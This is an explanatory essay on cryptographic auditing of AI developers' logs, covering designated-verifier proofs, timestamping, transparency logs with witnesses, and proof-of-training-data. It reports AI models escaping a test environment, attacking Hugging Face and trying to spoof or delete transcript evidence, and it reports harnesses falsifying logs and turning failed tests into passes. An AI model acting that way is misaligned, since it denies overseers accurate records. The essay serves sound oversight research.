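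This argument is weaker than it looks, because deniability doesn't keep anything secret. A leaked recipe for growing a pathogen works whether or not anyone can prove where it came from, and a rival can test a leaked training method by using it. Removing a signature would not have eased Anthropic's commercial worries about giving a House of Commons committee the unredacted METR report. Deniability mainly protects a developer from embarrassment and legal liability, and a regulator may need proof when a record would embarrass a developer or make it liable.

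The simplest kind of deniable authentication is a MAC whose key both parties know. The chat protocol OTR goes further and publishes each MAC key after use, so that anyone could have forged the old messages. TESLA also publishes its keys, but a TESLA tag becomes evidence if an outside party recorded it before its key was published. A regulator that promises a developer deniability must therefore not have the tags recorded in that way.

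*Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo, 1996) describes a way to use public keys to make a proof that convinces only one chosen person. To convince Bob of a statement, Alice proves that either the statement is true or she is Bob. Bob knows he didn't make the proof, so he believes the statement. Nobody else has reason to believe it, because Bob could have made the proof.

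Their method uses a commitment with a trapdoor. In the toy arithmetic of the previous section, let the regulator's private key be 5, so that its public key is 2^5 = 32. The developer commits to a score w with a random number r:

```
c = 2^w · 32^r               (mod 47)

score 0, r = 7:    2^0 · 32^7   =  7
score 1, r = 16:   2^1 · 32^16  =  7
```

The developer committed to a score of 0. With numbers of realistic size, it could not find the second line, but the regulator could, because it knows that 32 is 2^5 and only has to solve 1 + 5r = 0 + 5 · 7 mod 23 for r. The commitment therefore assures the regulator that the developer has not changed the score, but it can't prove this to anyone else, because the regulator could have opened it to a different score.

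The deniability fails if the regulator can convince outsiders that it doesn't know its own key, for example because it generated the key jointly with a newspaper and each has half. Jakobsson and colleagues suggest making the verifier prove beforehand that it knows the key. *Efficient Designated Verifier Signatures* (Saeednia, Kremer and Markowitch, 2003) uses Schnorr's scheme to build a version that only the named verifier can check. *Asymmetric Message Franking* (Tyagi, Grubbs and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to abuse reports in systems that hide users' identities from the platform.

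A regulator still can't use evidence of this kind to convince a judge. One solution is to name the court as a second verifier. Jakobsson and colleagues describe a proof for several verifiers that can be faked only if all of them cooperate. A court that holds one share of the key can believe the proof because it knows that it took no part in a forgery. A newspaper can't rule out that the court and the regulator forged the proof together.

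Hugo Krawczyk and Tal Rabin worked out another solution, the chameleon signature, in which the developer puts an ordinary signature on c. Suppose the regulator lies in court and opens c as a score of 1. The developer responds with its own opening, a score of 0, and anyone can now calculate the regulator's private key from the two:

```
(0 - 1) / (16 - 7)  =  -1/9  =  5     (mod 23)
```

The developer could not have found two openings, so the court knows that the regulator forged one. But if the regulator presents the genuine opening, the developer cannot produce another, and its failure to do so counts against it. A leaked record stays deniable, but a judge can still determine whether it is genuine.

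Both solutions rely on the difficulty of working out which exponent someone used. A developer that could do this in 2036 could calculate the regulator's key and disown a genuine log. Until a post-quantum version has survived long scrutiny, a regulator should require ordinary signatures on any record the law obliges a developer to keep. The regulator can offer deniability for voluntary disclosures, such as an early warning about a test that went badly, but developers will then have a reason to report their worst news that way.

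### What nuclear inspectors chose

For decades, nuclear inspectors have installed sensors in facilities whose owners might be cheating. The owners worry that the sensors will collect more than the agreement allows.

After nearly two decades of work at Sandia, Simmons announced a complete technical solution in his 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. The scheme concatenates two or more private authentication channels, so that each party needs to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody has to keep any of the data secret from anyone else. An arbiter can be persuaded that the data are authentic, because a forger would need every party's cooperation and no party alone can weaken the others' confidence.

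A shared-key code such as HMAC can convince a third party, provided that both sides trust the sensor that holds their keys. Suppose a sealed sensor contains one key from the host and another from the inspector, and uses each key to tag every reading. Each party has already given the arbiter a commitment to its key, so neither can later present a false key. In a dispute, both reveal their keys and the arbiter checks both tags. Neither party could have made the other's tag. Simmons assumed that the sensor was trustworthy and considered only cheating with the data.

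In practice, the field moved to signatures. Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key authentication for multilateral monitoring, particularly for the worldwide network of stations that detects nuclear tests. If many member states shared a key, any of them could forge data that the others would accept as authentic.

Sandia's item monitor, a device that guards containers of nuclear material, made the same move for more practical reasons. If anyone breaks the fibre-optic loop that seals a container, the monitor sends a message to the inspectors over the operator's own premises. Coram and colleagues describe four generations:

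- The first used shared keys to save battery power. Staff loaded two keys into each monitor by hand, so copies existed outside the device for a thief to steal, and the inspectors had to keep track of them all.
- The second generates a signing key inside the monitor and destroys it if someone tries to open the case. But the public key travels over the operator's network, so the operator could substitute its own and sign altered messages.
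- The third prevents this by having a machine that the inspectors control sign each monitor's public key in a secure place beforehand.
- The fourth also replaces the hand-loaded encryption keys with keys that the monitor and the inspectors' computer agree on over the network.

Sandia's main concerns were theft and bookkeeping, and it kept symmetric encryption throughout to save power. But signatures also let the inspectors give the operator the public key, so the operator can check the monitor's messages. Saving battery power has since become a weaker reason to use shared-key authentication. Brotz (2019) reported in *CoCIM Data Authentication* that Sandia had developed its own fast, low-power processor for ECDSA signatures.

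Pacific Northwest National Laboratory combined the two kinds of key in a device called the Red Box. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes how the box confirms that data came from authentic monitoring equipment, signs them and passes them to the host. The host can review and redact the data before forwarding them, and the inspectors can still trust what remains. An AI developer could do something similar by salting each log entry, signing the Merkle root and withholding the sensitive entries. The auditor would see that entries were missing but not what they contained.

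The best recent case for HMAC is *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, a 2025 poster by Mukhortova and Afonin for the organization that runs the test-ban network. They timed HMAC and ECDSA, both with SHA-256, on a desktop computer with a 3.9 GHz AMD processor and found HMAC faster. They recommend HMAC for high-volume data and signatures for critical evidence. This is sensible in their setting, where inspectors send readings from their tablets to their own team's server. The sender and receiver are on the same side, unlike a developer and its auditor.

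Mukhortova and Afonin also suggest designated-verifier signatures to protect inspectors from blackmail by the host. The "universal" kind lets someone who holds an ordinary signature convince one chosen verifier without handing the signature over, as Baek, Safavi-Naini and Susilo explain in *Universal Designated Verifier Signature Proof*. An auditor could use it to show a regulator that the developer had signed a log, without giving the regulator anything to leak. Mukhortova and Afonin mistakenly describe it as a way to turn a restricted signature into a public one.

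### Sealed sensors and developers' logs

The nuclear precedents fit AI audits because in both cases the two sides distrust each other, the data are sensitive and travel over the inspected party's own network, and a third party may have to judge the result.

The comparison fails because the equipment is controlled differently. A monitor's signature is good evidence because the inspectors supplied or examined the monitor and a seal protects its key. Even so, inspectors worry about the time the host spends alone with it. Hosts check inspection equipment for safety and for hidden recording, sometimes without an inspector present, and *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls this "a prime opportunity for tampering". Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* treats equipment as host-provided if the host was the last party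 to have sole control of it, even if it came straight from a shop. By that test, all of an AI developer's logging software is host-provided, and the developer never gives up control of it.

The monitor also reports something simple, such as whether a loop is intact, whereas a training log contains whatever the developer's software writes. Adding an auditor's key to that software would not reproduce Simmons's scheme, because the developer could read the key or use the software to tag an invented log. The key would have to be in a device that both sides trust, such as the optical network taps that nacicankaya proposes for data centres in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*.

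## Proving the date and showing everyone the same log

Even if nobody steals its signing key, a developer can cheat in two ways and still produce valid signatures. It can rewrite its March log in October, date it March and sign it. It can also sign two versions of the log in March, then send one to the auditor and the other to the regulator.

If someone other than the developer can confirm when the log existed, the developer can't backdate it without being caught. Cryptographers call showing people different versions of the log equivocation, and the auditor and the regulator can detect it by checking whether their copies match.

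### Timestamps that depend on strangers

The simplest timestamping service receives a digest, adds the date, signs both and sends them back. It never sees the document and doesn't have to store anything. But it can sign a false date for a good customer, and a large AI developer would be a very good customer. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, solved this by linking each certificate to the ones before it. For request number n the service signs:

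```
C(n) = ( n, time, client, digest, L(n) )
L(n) = ( time, client and digest of request n-1, H(L(n-1)) )
```

When the next request arrives, the service also tells client n who made it.

Suppose the developer's March digest was request 5,000 and a hospital made request 5,001. In October the developer persuades the service to issue a new certificate 5,000 with a different digest. The hospital's certificate still contains the original digest, so an auditor who calls the hospital will discover the fraud. The auditor can also check with client 5,002 and later clients. The service can't postdate a certificate either, because it doesn't yet have the requests that will come just before the false date. Haber and Stornetta acknowledge that the service could still fabricate a chain of certificates longer than even the most suspicious auditor would check.

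Publishing the chain's latest digest prevents that. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) reports that a company called Surety has run a chain of this kind since 1995 and printed its digest in the New York Times. To insert a backdated document, Surety would have to replace old newspapers in libraries.

Haber and Stornetta also described a method that needs no service. A public formula uses the log's digest to select k members of a large group, who must all sign the date. A developer could keep making harmless changes to its log until the formula selected only members willing to sign a false date. If a fraction p of the group would do so, this takes about (1/p)^k attempts. With k = 128 and half the group corrupt, that is 2^128 attempts. If nine in ten are corrupt, k has to be about 843 to require as many attempts. There aren't nearly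 enough independent AI auditors for this, so a linked service is more realistic.

Timestamping is most useful when a company stamps everything routinely, before it knows which documents will turn out to be incriminating. This works well for millions of transcripts, because nobody knows which one will matter months later. It works less well for item 217, because the developer can see immediately that a score of 0 is bad and can change it before asking for a stamp.

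### Inside a timestamp token

Most timestamp authorities use the format from Adams, Cain and colleagues' *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, a 2001 internet standard better known as RFC 3161. The developer sends a digest and usually a random number. The authority returns a signed token with these fields, shown here with invented values:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
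|---|---|---|
| version | 1 | version of the format |
| policy | 1.3.6.1.4.1.99999.1 | identifies the rules the authority follows |
| messageImprint | SHA-256, 9f2c... | the hash function and the developer's digest |
| serialNumber | 80421177 | a number the authority never reuses |
| genTime | 2026-03-31 18:00:04 UTC | when the authority made the token |
| accuracy | 1 second | how far off genTime might be |
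| ordering | false | whether genTime alone is enough to sort this authority's tokens |
| nonce | 5d07... | the developer's random number, which prevents anyone from passing off an old token as the reply |
| tsa | Example Time Ltd | the authority's name |
| extensions | none | room for additions |

An authority may leave out the fields after genTime, except that it must return the nonce if the developer sent one. The accuracy field matters when two events are close together. If a developer has its pass mark stamped at 18:00:04 and the score at 18:00:05, each with an accuracy of one second, the tokens don't prove that the pass mark came first.

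The token doesn't name the party that asked for it, so the developer should sign the log first and then have the authority timestamp the signature. The timestamp also guards against a later claim that someone stole the key.

A timestamp token proves only that a log existed by a certain date. The log might be much older, and the developer might have had several versions stamped so that it could later produce whichever one suits it.

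### The earliest possible date

Sometimes an auditor needs to know that a record is not too old. Suppose the developer says that it fixed the model and repeated the pathogen test in June, and the auditor suspects that it relabelled some results from March. A record that contains a value nobody could have known before June can't be older than June. Haber and Stornetta's certificates have this property because they contain other clients' unpredictable digests. A public randomness beacon, which publishes new random values at regular intervals, is more convenient:

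```
09:00   the beacon publishes a random value v
        the developer completes a record that contains v
09:10   a timestamp authority stamps the record's digest
```

So the developer completed this exact string of bits between 09:00 and 09:10. But it could still have pasted v into a file of results from March. The value dates the test itself only if it affects the test, for example by determining which items the developer uses or the order in which the model receives them. Haber and Stornetta give the example of a telephone switch that needs linking data from the last call before it can connect the next one.

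The audit rules should also specify in advance which beacon value to use. Otherwise the developer can repeat the test with several values and keep the best result.

### Forward security and the first key

A timestamp doesn't protect entries that the developer writes after it. Forward-secure logging, which Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee formalized in the 1990s, protects each entry as soon as the software has written it:

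1. The logging software starts with a secret key K1 and uses it to compute an HMAC tag for the first entry.
2. It computes K2 = F(K1), where F is a function that nobody can reverse, and erases K1.
3. It tags the second entry with K2, computes K3, erases K2, and continues in the same way.

An intruder who breaks in at entry 500 finds only the key K500. They can forge that entry and all later ones, but they can't change the first 499 without being caught.

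At an AI company, the intruder might be one of the company's own models. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an incident this year in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research investigated and documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence. That threat is a good reason for a developer to use forward-secure logging.

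But it doesn't protect an auditor from the developer. The developer created K1, and nobody can prove that it erased every copy. With a copy of K1, it could compute all the later keys, rewrite the log from the first entry and give every entry a correct tag. An auditor can check forward-secure signatures with a public key, but the developer could still have kept the first private key.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) explains that once an attacker fully controls a machine, no logging system can guarantee that new entries are true, and only entries written earlier can be protected. A developer under audit controls the machine from the beginning, so there are no earlier entries to protect. Forward security would help the auditor only if a device the auditor trusts generated K1 and never released it.

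### Renewing timestamps over ten years

Haber and Stornetta point out that breaking a timestamping system's cryptography casts doubt on every timestamp it ever issued, whereas last year's payments remain valid if someone breaks the cryptography of a payment system. They propose stamping each old timestamp again with a stronger method before the break. The new timestamp proves that the old one existed when nobody could have forged it.

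Gondrom (2007), in *ERS*, set out a standard format for such evidence, the Evidence Record Syntax, also known as RFC 4998. One timestamp on a Merkle root can cover a whole group of records. For a log that has to last ten years, the history might look like this, with everything after 2026 invented:

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | The developer signs a SHA-256 root | An authority stamps it, using ECDSA |
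| January 2027 | Doubts about ECDSA increase | The auditor gets an ML-DSA token that covers the old token |
| 2031 | The authority's certificate is about to expire | The auditor has the 2027 token stamped again |
| 2033 | Cryptographers get close to a SHA-256 collision | The auditor rehashes the records and all the tokens with SHA-512 and has the new root stamped |
| 2036 | A court asks about the log | The auditor produces the records and all four tokens |

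The court starts with the 2033 token, which uses methods that are still secure. This token proves that the records and the older tokens existed in 2033, before anyone could produce a SHA-256 collision. The court then checks the older tokens in the same way, back to March 2026.

The renewals in 2027 and 2031 take little work because the auditor only has to hash a token. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Brandner and Hunter, 2004), an early draft of the standard, calls this simple renewal. It calls the 2033 kind complex because someone has to read every record again. *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*, the manual page from the cryptography library Bouncy Castle, lists functions for both.

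An auditor who holds only SHA-256 digests can't carry out the complex kind alone, because it requires the original files, and a developer with something to hide might not provide them in 2033. The auditor can avoid this problem by also asking for a SHA-512 digest in 2026 and having both digests timestamped together.

Renewal also depends on the public learning about a weakness before anyone exploits it. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI knew about weaknesses that they had not described publicly, so a developer might learn of a break before its auditor does. Renewing every year, even when no new weakness has been reported, takes little work and shortens the time in which someone could use a secret break. The auditor should arrange the renewals, since the developer might benefit if the evidence lapsed.

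### Proving that a log has only grown

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that lets anyone look for website certificates that an authority issued wrongly. Each log is a Merkle tree, and its operator regularly publishes a signed tree head, which contains the number of entries, the time, the root and the operator's signature. A site can use an inclusion proof, the short list of neighbouring digests described earlier, to prove that its certificate is in the log. A consistency proof shows that a newer tree contains all the entries of an older one, unchanged and in the same order.

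Take the tree of eight entries from the section on hash values. Suppose the auditor received a tree head when the log had only six entries, and now receives one for all eight:

```
R6 = H(1 ‖ h0123 ‖ h45)
R8 = H(1 ‖ h0123 ‖ H(1 ‖ h45 ‖ h67))
```

The consistency proof is the list h0123, h45, h67. The auditor uses h0123 and h45 to recompute the old root, then uses all three digests to recompute the new one. Since h0123 and h45 appear in both calculations, the first six entries must be the same in both trees.

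A toy version uses two-digit digests. It joins two digests by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. The eight entries have the digests 12, 50, 31, 8, 77, 24, 63 and 90.

```
h01 = 86    h23 = 49    h45 = 99    h67 = 19

h0123 = 3·86 + 7·49 = 601  ->   1
R6    = 3·1  + 7·99 = 696  ->  96
h4567 = 3·99 + 7·19 = 430  ->  30
R8    = 3·1  + 7·30 = 213  ->  13
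```

The auditor already has the old root, 96. The operator sends the new root, 13, and the proof (1, 99, 19). The auditor calculates both roots from the proof, and they match the ones the auditor has.

Suppose the operator had altered the sixth entry in the meantime, changing its digest from 24 to 25. Then h45 becomes 6, h4567 becomes 51 and the new root becomes 60. If the operator puts 6 in the proof, the auditor gets 45 for the old root instead of 96. If the operator puts in the old value of h45, 99, the auditor gets the correct old root but gets 13 for the new root instead of 60. With a real hash function, the operator would need a collision to make both roots match.

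These proofs stay short as the log grows. For the roughly 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's widened search, a consistency proof would contain at most 30 digests, or 960 bytes.

### Split views, gossip and witnesses

A dishonest operator can pass all these checks and still show people different logs, which is called a split view. The operator keeps two trees that agree up to some entry and then diverge, for example with a score of 0 for item 217 in one and 1 in the other. It signs tree heads for both, but gives the auditor heads and proofs from only one tree and the regulator heads and proofs from only the other. The operator must then keep the auditor and regulator from ever comparing heads, because no consistency proof can connect a head signed after the trees diverge to a later head from the other tree.

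Readers can expose a split view by comparing their tree heads, a practice called gossip. If two heads have the same number of entries but different roots, the operator's signatures on both prove the fraud to anyone. If the heads differ in size, the readers ask the operator for a consistency proof between them. An operator that has split the view can't produce one, but it can pretend that its server is down, so the audit rules should set a deadline for providing the proof.

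An auditor and a regulator who are on speaking terms need only exchange one email a month. If there are many readers, or confidentiality rules keep them apart, independent witnesses can do the comparing:

1. The operator sends each witness the new tree head and a consistency proof from the last head that this witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof, signs the new head and remembers it.
3. Readers reject any head that doesn't have enough witness signatures.

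Witnesses see only digests, so universities or even rival developers can act as witnesses. An honest witness signs heads from only one branch. If there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures, a split view needs eight signatures, so at least three witnesses must sign both branches. If readers require only three signatures, one corrupt witness can be enough to create a split view.

Witnesses watch one log, identified by its public key. A developer could avoid their checks by running a second log for the regulator, so the audit rules should specify which log counts.

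### Choosing where to lodge a digest

Lodging a digest with an outside party is known as anchoring. The options differ mainly in who has to be honest:

| Anchor | Who has to be honest about the date | Does it expose a second version of a log? |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | the authority | no, because it stamps whatever it receives |
| Transparency log | the operator, or enough of the witnesses | yes, if the developer must use one named log and readers can search it |
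| Public blockchain | most of the operators who run the network | yes, if the developer must use one named account |
| Digest sent to the regulator | the regulator | yes, if the auditor and the regulator compare digests |

Bindschaedler and colleagues favor a blockchain for disputes between organizations, because every other option requires the two sides to agree beforehand on whom to trust. They accept that a timestamp authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. The blockchain's advantage is small in an AI audit, since a regulator can name an authority or a log.

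Even with a blockchain, readers still have to agree on which account and which program on it belong to the developer. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the operator can publish this in a signed statement. But a dishonest developer could give the auditor and the regulator different statements, which would bring back the split view.

Sending a signed digest to the regulator is the simplest choice. The signature shows that the digest came from the developer, so a court has to trust the regulator only about the date. If an independent authority has also timestamped the digest, both the regulator and the authority would have to lie to backdate it. The regulator should return a signed receipt so that it can't later deny having received the digest.

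### Measured costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their system on simulated agent logs, using an Apple computer with 16 GB of memory. Plain logging took a median of 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, and the full system took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. They also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits, missing the one to the last event because there was no later entry to check it against. It detected none of the forks. The full system, with its roots anchored on a blockchain, detected every edit and every fork. A dishonest developer would recompute the later hashes after an edit, but the simulated tamperer did not, so the test overstates how well a hash chain alone detects tampering.

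They measured the computation that each anchor needed on a test network and estimated that an anchor would cost about $6.89 on Ethereum and a fifth of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. At those prices, anchoring one root every evening for ten years would cost about $25,000 on Ethereum or about $8 on the cheaper network, either of which a company that trains large models could easily afford.

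Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much software slows down when it makes sure each record will survive a crash. Beshane's software checks each request to an AI system against a policy and returns a signed receipt for the decision. On an Apple M4 Pro, it handled about 27,000 requests a second when it left the records in the operating system's temporary memory, but only about 242 when it waited for the disk to store each one. Waiting also raised the median delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. That delay is practical for a training run that logs a line every few seconds, but not for a busy chatbot service.

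Beshane's receipts show whether the software waited for data to be written to disk. This helps auditors because a developer could otherwise blame a crash for a missing record. Putting 100,000 records into a signed Merkle tree took 97 milliseconds. Beshane warns that a signer can give different people different histories unless those people compare tree heads or use an outside witness.

### Model signing, SCITT and the 2026 drafts

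The tools and draft standards for AI records differ in how much of this they require:

| Scheme | Status | Signature | Outside anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF model signing | in use since 2025 | required | optional |
| SCITT | proposed internet standard, June 2026 | required | entry in a transparency service required, outside witnesses not required |
| Agent Audit Trail | one author's draft, August 2026 | optional | optional |
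| VAP | one author's draft, July 2026 | expected | suggested |

Model signing is the most established of these practices. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that signs the files of a model of any size. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's and Google's model hubs have adopted the specification. Signers can use Sigstore, a public signing service, which records the signing in a transparency log called Rekor, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. They can also use an ordinary key pair and skip the log. The instructions for *model-signing 1.1.1* also show how to use a private Sigstore installation, but a developer that runs its own log could show different people different versions of it. With all of these options, the signature covers the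 finished model and not the records of its training.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes SCITT, a more general architecture that was designed for statements about software but also works for other content. A developer signs a statement, which can contain just a digest if the record is secret. A transparency service checks the signature, adds the statement to its log and returns a signed inclusion proof, called a receipt. The standard forbids forks but makes consistency proofs optional, so an auditor who wants to check for forks should insist on a service that offers these proofs.

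SCITT also allows a service whose signing key is stolen to roll back its log to a point before the theft and issue new receipts from there. A dishonest service could fake a theft to remove an awkward entry. An auditor who kept the old receipt would notice, but the service could claim that the thief had issued it. If the receipt had a timestamp from before the alleged theft, the service could not use that excuse.

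Many people are trying to adapt SCITT to AI. On November 23, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* listed 39 related drafts, roughly half of them about AI agents or models. One proposes a way to register the criteria for an evaluation before running it. Anyone can submit a draft, and none of the 39 is a standard yet.

The Agent Audit Trail draft requires less than SCITT. The August version of this IETF draft adds an optional RFC 3161 timestamp, which it recommends only for the top two of its five trust levels. The draft forbids backdating, but its checking procedure tests only that each entry's recorded time is no earlier than the previous entry's. A developer could rewrite the whole log later, with false times, and still pass this test.

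In *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, Kamimura (2026) builds on SCITT and suggests that industries adopting the framework consider requiring operators to lodge Merkle roots regularly with an outside system, so that even the transparency service can't rewrite its history. This is the right approach when the suspect might control the service.

Kamimura also promises that auditors will be able to prove they have received all the records, but Merkle proofs can show this only for records that entered the log. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a company can refuse to register its statements, or register only some of them.

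## Why an authentic training record can still be incomplete or false

Suppose the developer switches off its logging software and trains a model on laboratory protocols for growing pathogens in a short run, R18. It then falsely tells a regulator that it trained no model on such protocols this year. The log of its official run, R17, is accurate. The developer hashes that log, signs it, has it timestamped and registers it in a transparency log. Every check described so far passes, because R18 isn't recorded in any of the files the checks compare.

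These checks protect the integrity of a record by detecting changes made after someone hashed or signed it. They don't ensure that the record is true or that it contains everything it should.

### Refuting a claim and supporting it

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turned the point about completeness into a proof. They wrote about agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as email, but the argument also applies to training. An auditor judges a claim and returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Applied to the developer's claim about pathogen protocols, the proof goes like this:

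1. In one possible world, the developer trained only R17, on harmless data, and the claim is true.
2. In another, it also trained R18 on the protocols without logging it, and the claim is false.
3. The auditor receives the same files, digests, signatures and timestamps in both worlds.
4. A rule that reads only those files must return the same verdict in both.
5. "Supported" would be wrong in the second world and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

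Adding signatures or lodging more digests with outsiders doesn't help, because these would also be the same in both worlds.

Refuting the claim is much easier, because one entry for a shard of pathogen protocols in an authentic log is enough, however many other entries are missing. For this case, Zhao and colleagues assume that the audited party may leave out actions but never invents them. A real developer might invent entries, but it has little reason to invent one that incriminates it. To support the claim, the auditor needs records that the developer doesn't write and that would have captured any violation.

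Even an outside record may not show who took an action. In an invented example from Zhao and colleagues, a firm's mail gateway logs four emails with attachments from an agent's account, while the agent's own signed log contains three. The auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have used the same account. The auditor could tell only if the gateway also recorded which program sent each email.

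### A hash chain that verified 28 false logs

Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) on harnesses. A harness is the software that runs an agent, passes its commands to tools and writes the log. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of a coding harness called aider, then made the harness falsify the log while writing it. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check. They were certain to pass because the harness hashed the entries after falsifying them, so this part of the experiment illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

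A separate process, which the harness could not control, kept its own ledger of messages to and from the model, programs started and files changed. Comparing this ledger with the harness's log exposed all 28 falsifications. Anything found only in the ledger had been omitted from the log, and anything found only in the log was fabricated.

Dai and colleagues also tested the comparison on new logs, using rules fixed in advance. It caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. On an earlier set, when it allowed only the exceptions named beforehand, it flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs, mostly because of one harmless quirk in how runs end. Careful reading of the logs could not replace a second account. Of three AI models, the one best at telling altered logs from unaltered ones noticed 49% of the alterations, and panels of three people noticed 37%.

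Logs can also lose entries when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, dropped some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 ordinary runs, and nothing in its logs revealed the gaps.

The outside ledger also has to record the right events. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test result to a pass before reporting it to the model, so the ledger of messages also showed a pass. The operating system's record of how the test program ended revealed the change in all 11 runs in which the software test had failed.

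Dai and colleagues assumed that whoever ran the ledger was honest. They checked the ledger against the model provider's own records of 708 calls, and all of them matched. But a company testing its own model runs the ledger and is also the provider. It would control both sets of records, so a second log would be useful to an auditor only if someone outside the company kept it.

### Proof-of-training-data

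Unlike the entries in an agent's log, each checkpoint in a training log has to follow from the previous checkpoint, the data and the code, so an auditor can check it by retraining. Suppose the developer secretly adds a shard of pathogen protocols, bio-0007, to R17. An auditor who retrains that stretch with only the declared data will get different weights. But retraining is expensive. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) pointed out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that repeated every run in full would need to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

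They proposed a cheaper method called proof-of-training-data, in which the auditor receives the data, the code and the checkpoints:

1. The developer hashes every training example, then hashes all those digests together with a 32-bit number of its choice. The result is a seed that fixes both the initial weights and the order of the data.
2. It trains the model and saves checkpoints as usual.
3. The auditor recomputes the seed and confirms that the initial weights and the data order match it.
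4. For each stretch between checkpoints, the auditor samples about 1% of the examples and tests whether the model has memorized them.
5. The auditor retrains any stretch that looks suspicious.

The seed depends on the training data, so changing one bit of one example changes the starting point for training. Without the seed, a developer could pick a convenient starting point and arrange or invent data that led from there to the weights it already had.

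The memorization test relies on models briefly overfitting to whatever they have just seen. For an example d, the auditor calculates:

```
memorization of d  =  average loss on held-out examples  -  loss on d
```

The value usually peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then fades.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, by simulating several kinds of cheating. When they joined the start of one run to the end of another, the weights jumped and the model abruptly lost its memorization of earlier data. Averaging the weights on either side hid the jump, but the averaged checkpoints had not memorized the data they were supposed to have seen. The test also detected skipped data, even when it was as little as 5% of the declared data.

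Secret additions were harder to catch. The memorization test missed them completely, because an auditor can't test for examples it doesn't know about. But adding 50% more text of the same kind to one stretch of training, or 5% more from a different source, moved the weights unusually far, so the auditor knew where to retrain.

The new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. But they can miss a modest amount of data added in a few stretches of training, which is how a developer would hide bio-0007 or plant a backdoor. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer must have the data before training starts to create the seed.

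Later researchers wanted stronger guarantees. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, objected that models may not always overfit in this way. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, thought such methods might suit only low-value tasks. Both groups went back to rerunning the training and looked for ways to resolve cases where the results differ.

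### Finding the first step that differs

In the scheme by Srivastava and colleagues, the developer puts the digests of its checkpoints into a Merkle tree and gives the auditor the root. The auditor repeats the training and builds its own tree. If the roots match, the audit ends. Otherwise the two sides compare branches and follow one that differs down the tree until they reach two neighbouring checkpoints where the first matches and the second doesn't. For 1,024 checkpoints this takes ten rounds. A judge then has to rerun only the training between those two checkpoints to see who is wrong. A developer that refuses to reveal part of its tree fails the audit.

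Arun and colleagues narrow the dispute further, first to one training step and then to one operation within it, such as a single matrix multiplication. To find the step, each side saves a few checkpoints, reruns the disputed interval with more closely spaced ones, and repeats. With 20 checkpoints at each level, this adds less than 6% to the original computation. The judge then reruns only the disputed operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

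The search leaves the judge with little work, but the auditor still has to repeat the whole run. Arun and colleagues designed their system for customers who hire two computing firms to do the same job, and it gives the right answer as long as one of the firms is honest. To act as the second firm for a $100 million training run, an auditor would have to spend a similar amount.

### Why honest reruns get different digests

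Both schemes need honest reruns to produce exactly the same bits, and GPUs normally don't. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits:

```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4  =  100 + 0.4  =  100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)  =  100 + 0.8  =  101
```

A GPU splits each large sum among thousands of threads, and different models of GPU split it differently, so rounding gives slightly different results. The differences start in the last digits, which is enough to change a checkpoint's digest, and grow over many training steps. Accepting weights that match only approximately is risky, because researchers have forged training records that fit within such tolerances.

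Srivastava and colleagues restored exact matches with a rounding log. The developer and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer of the network, which removes nearly all the discrepancies. Occasionally their results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer logs whether each value near a boundary was rounded up or down, and the auditor rounds it the same way.

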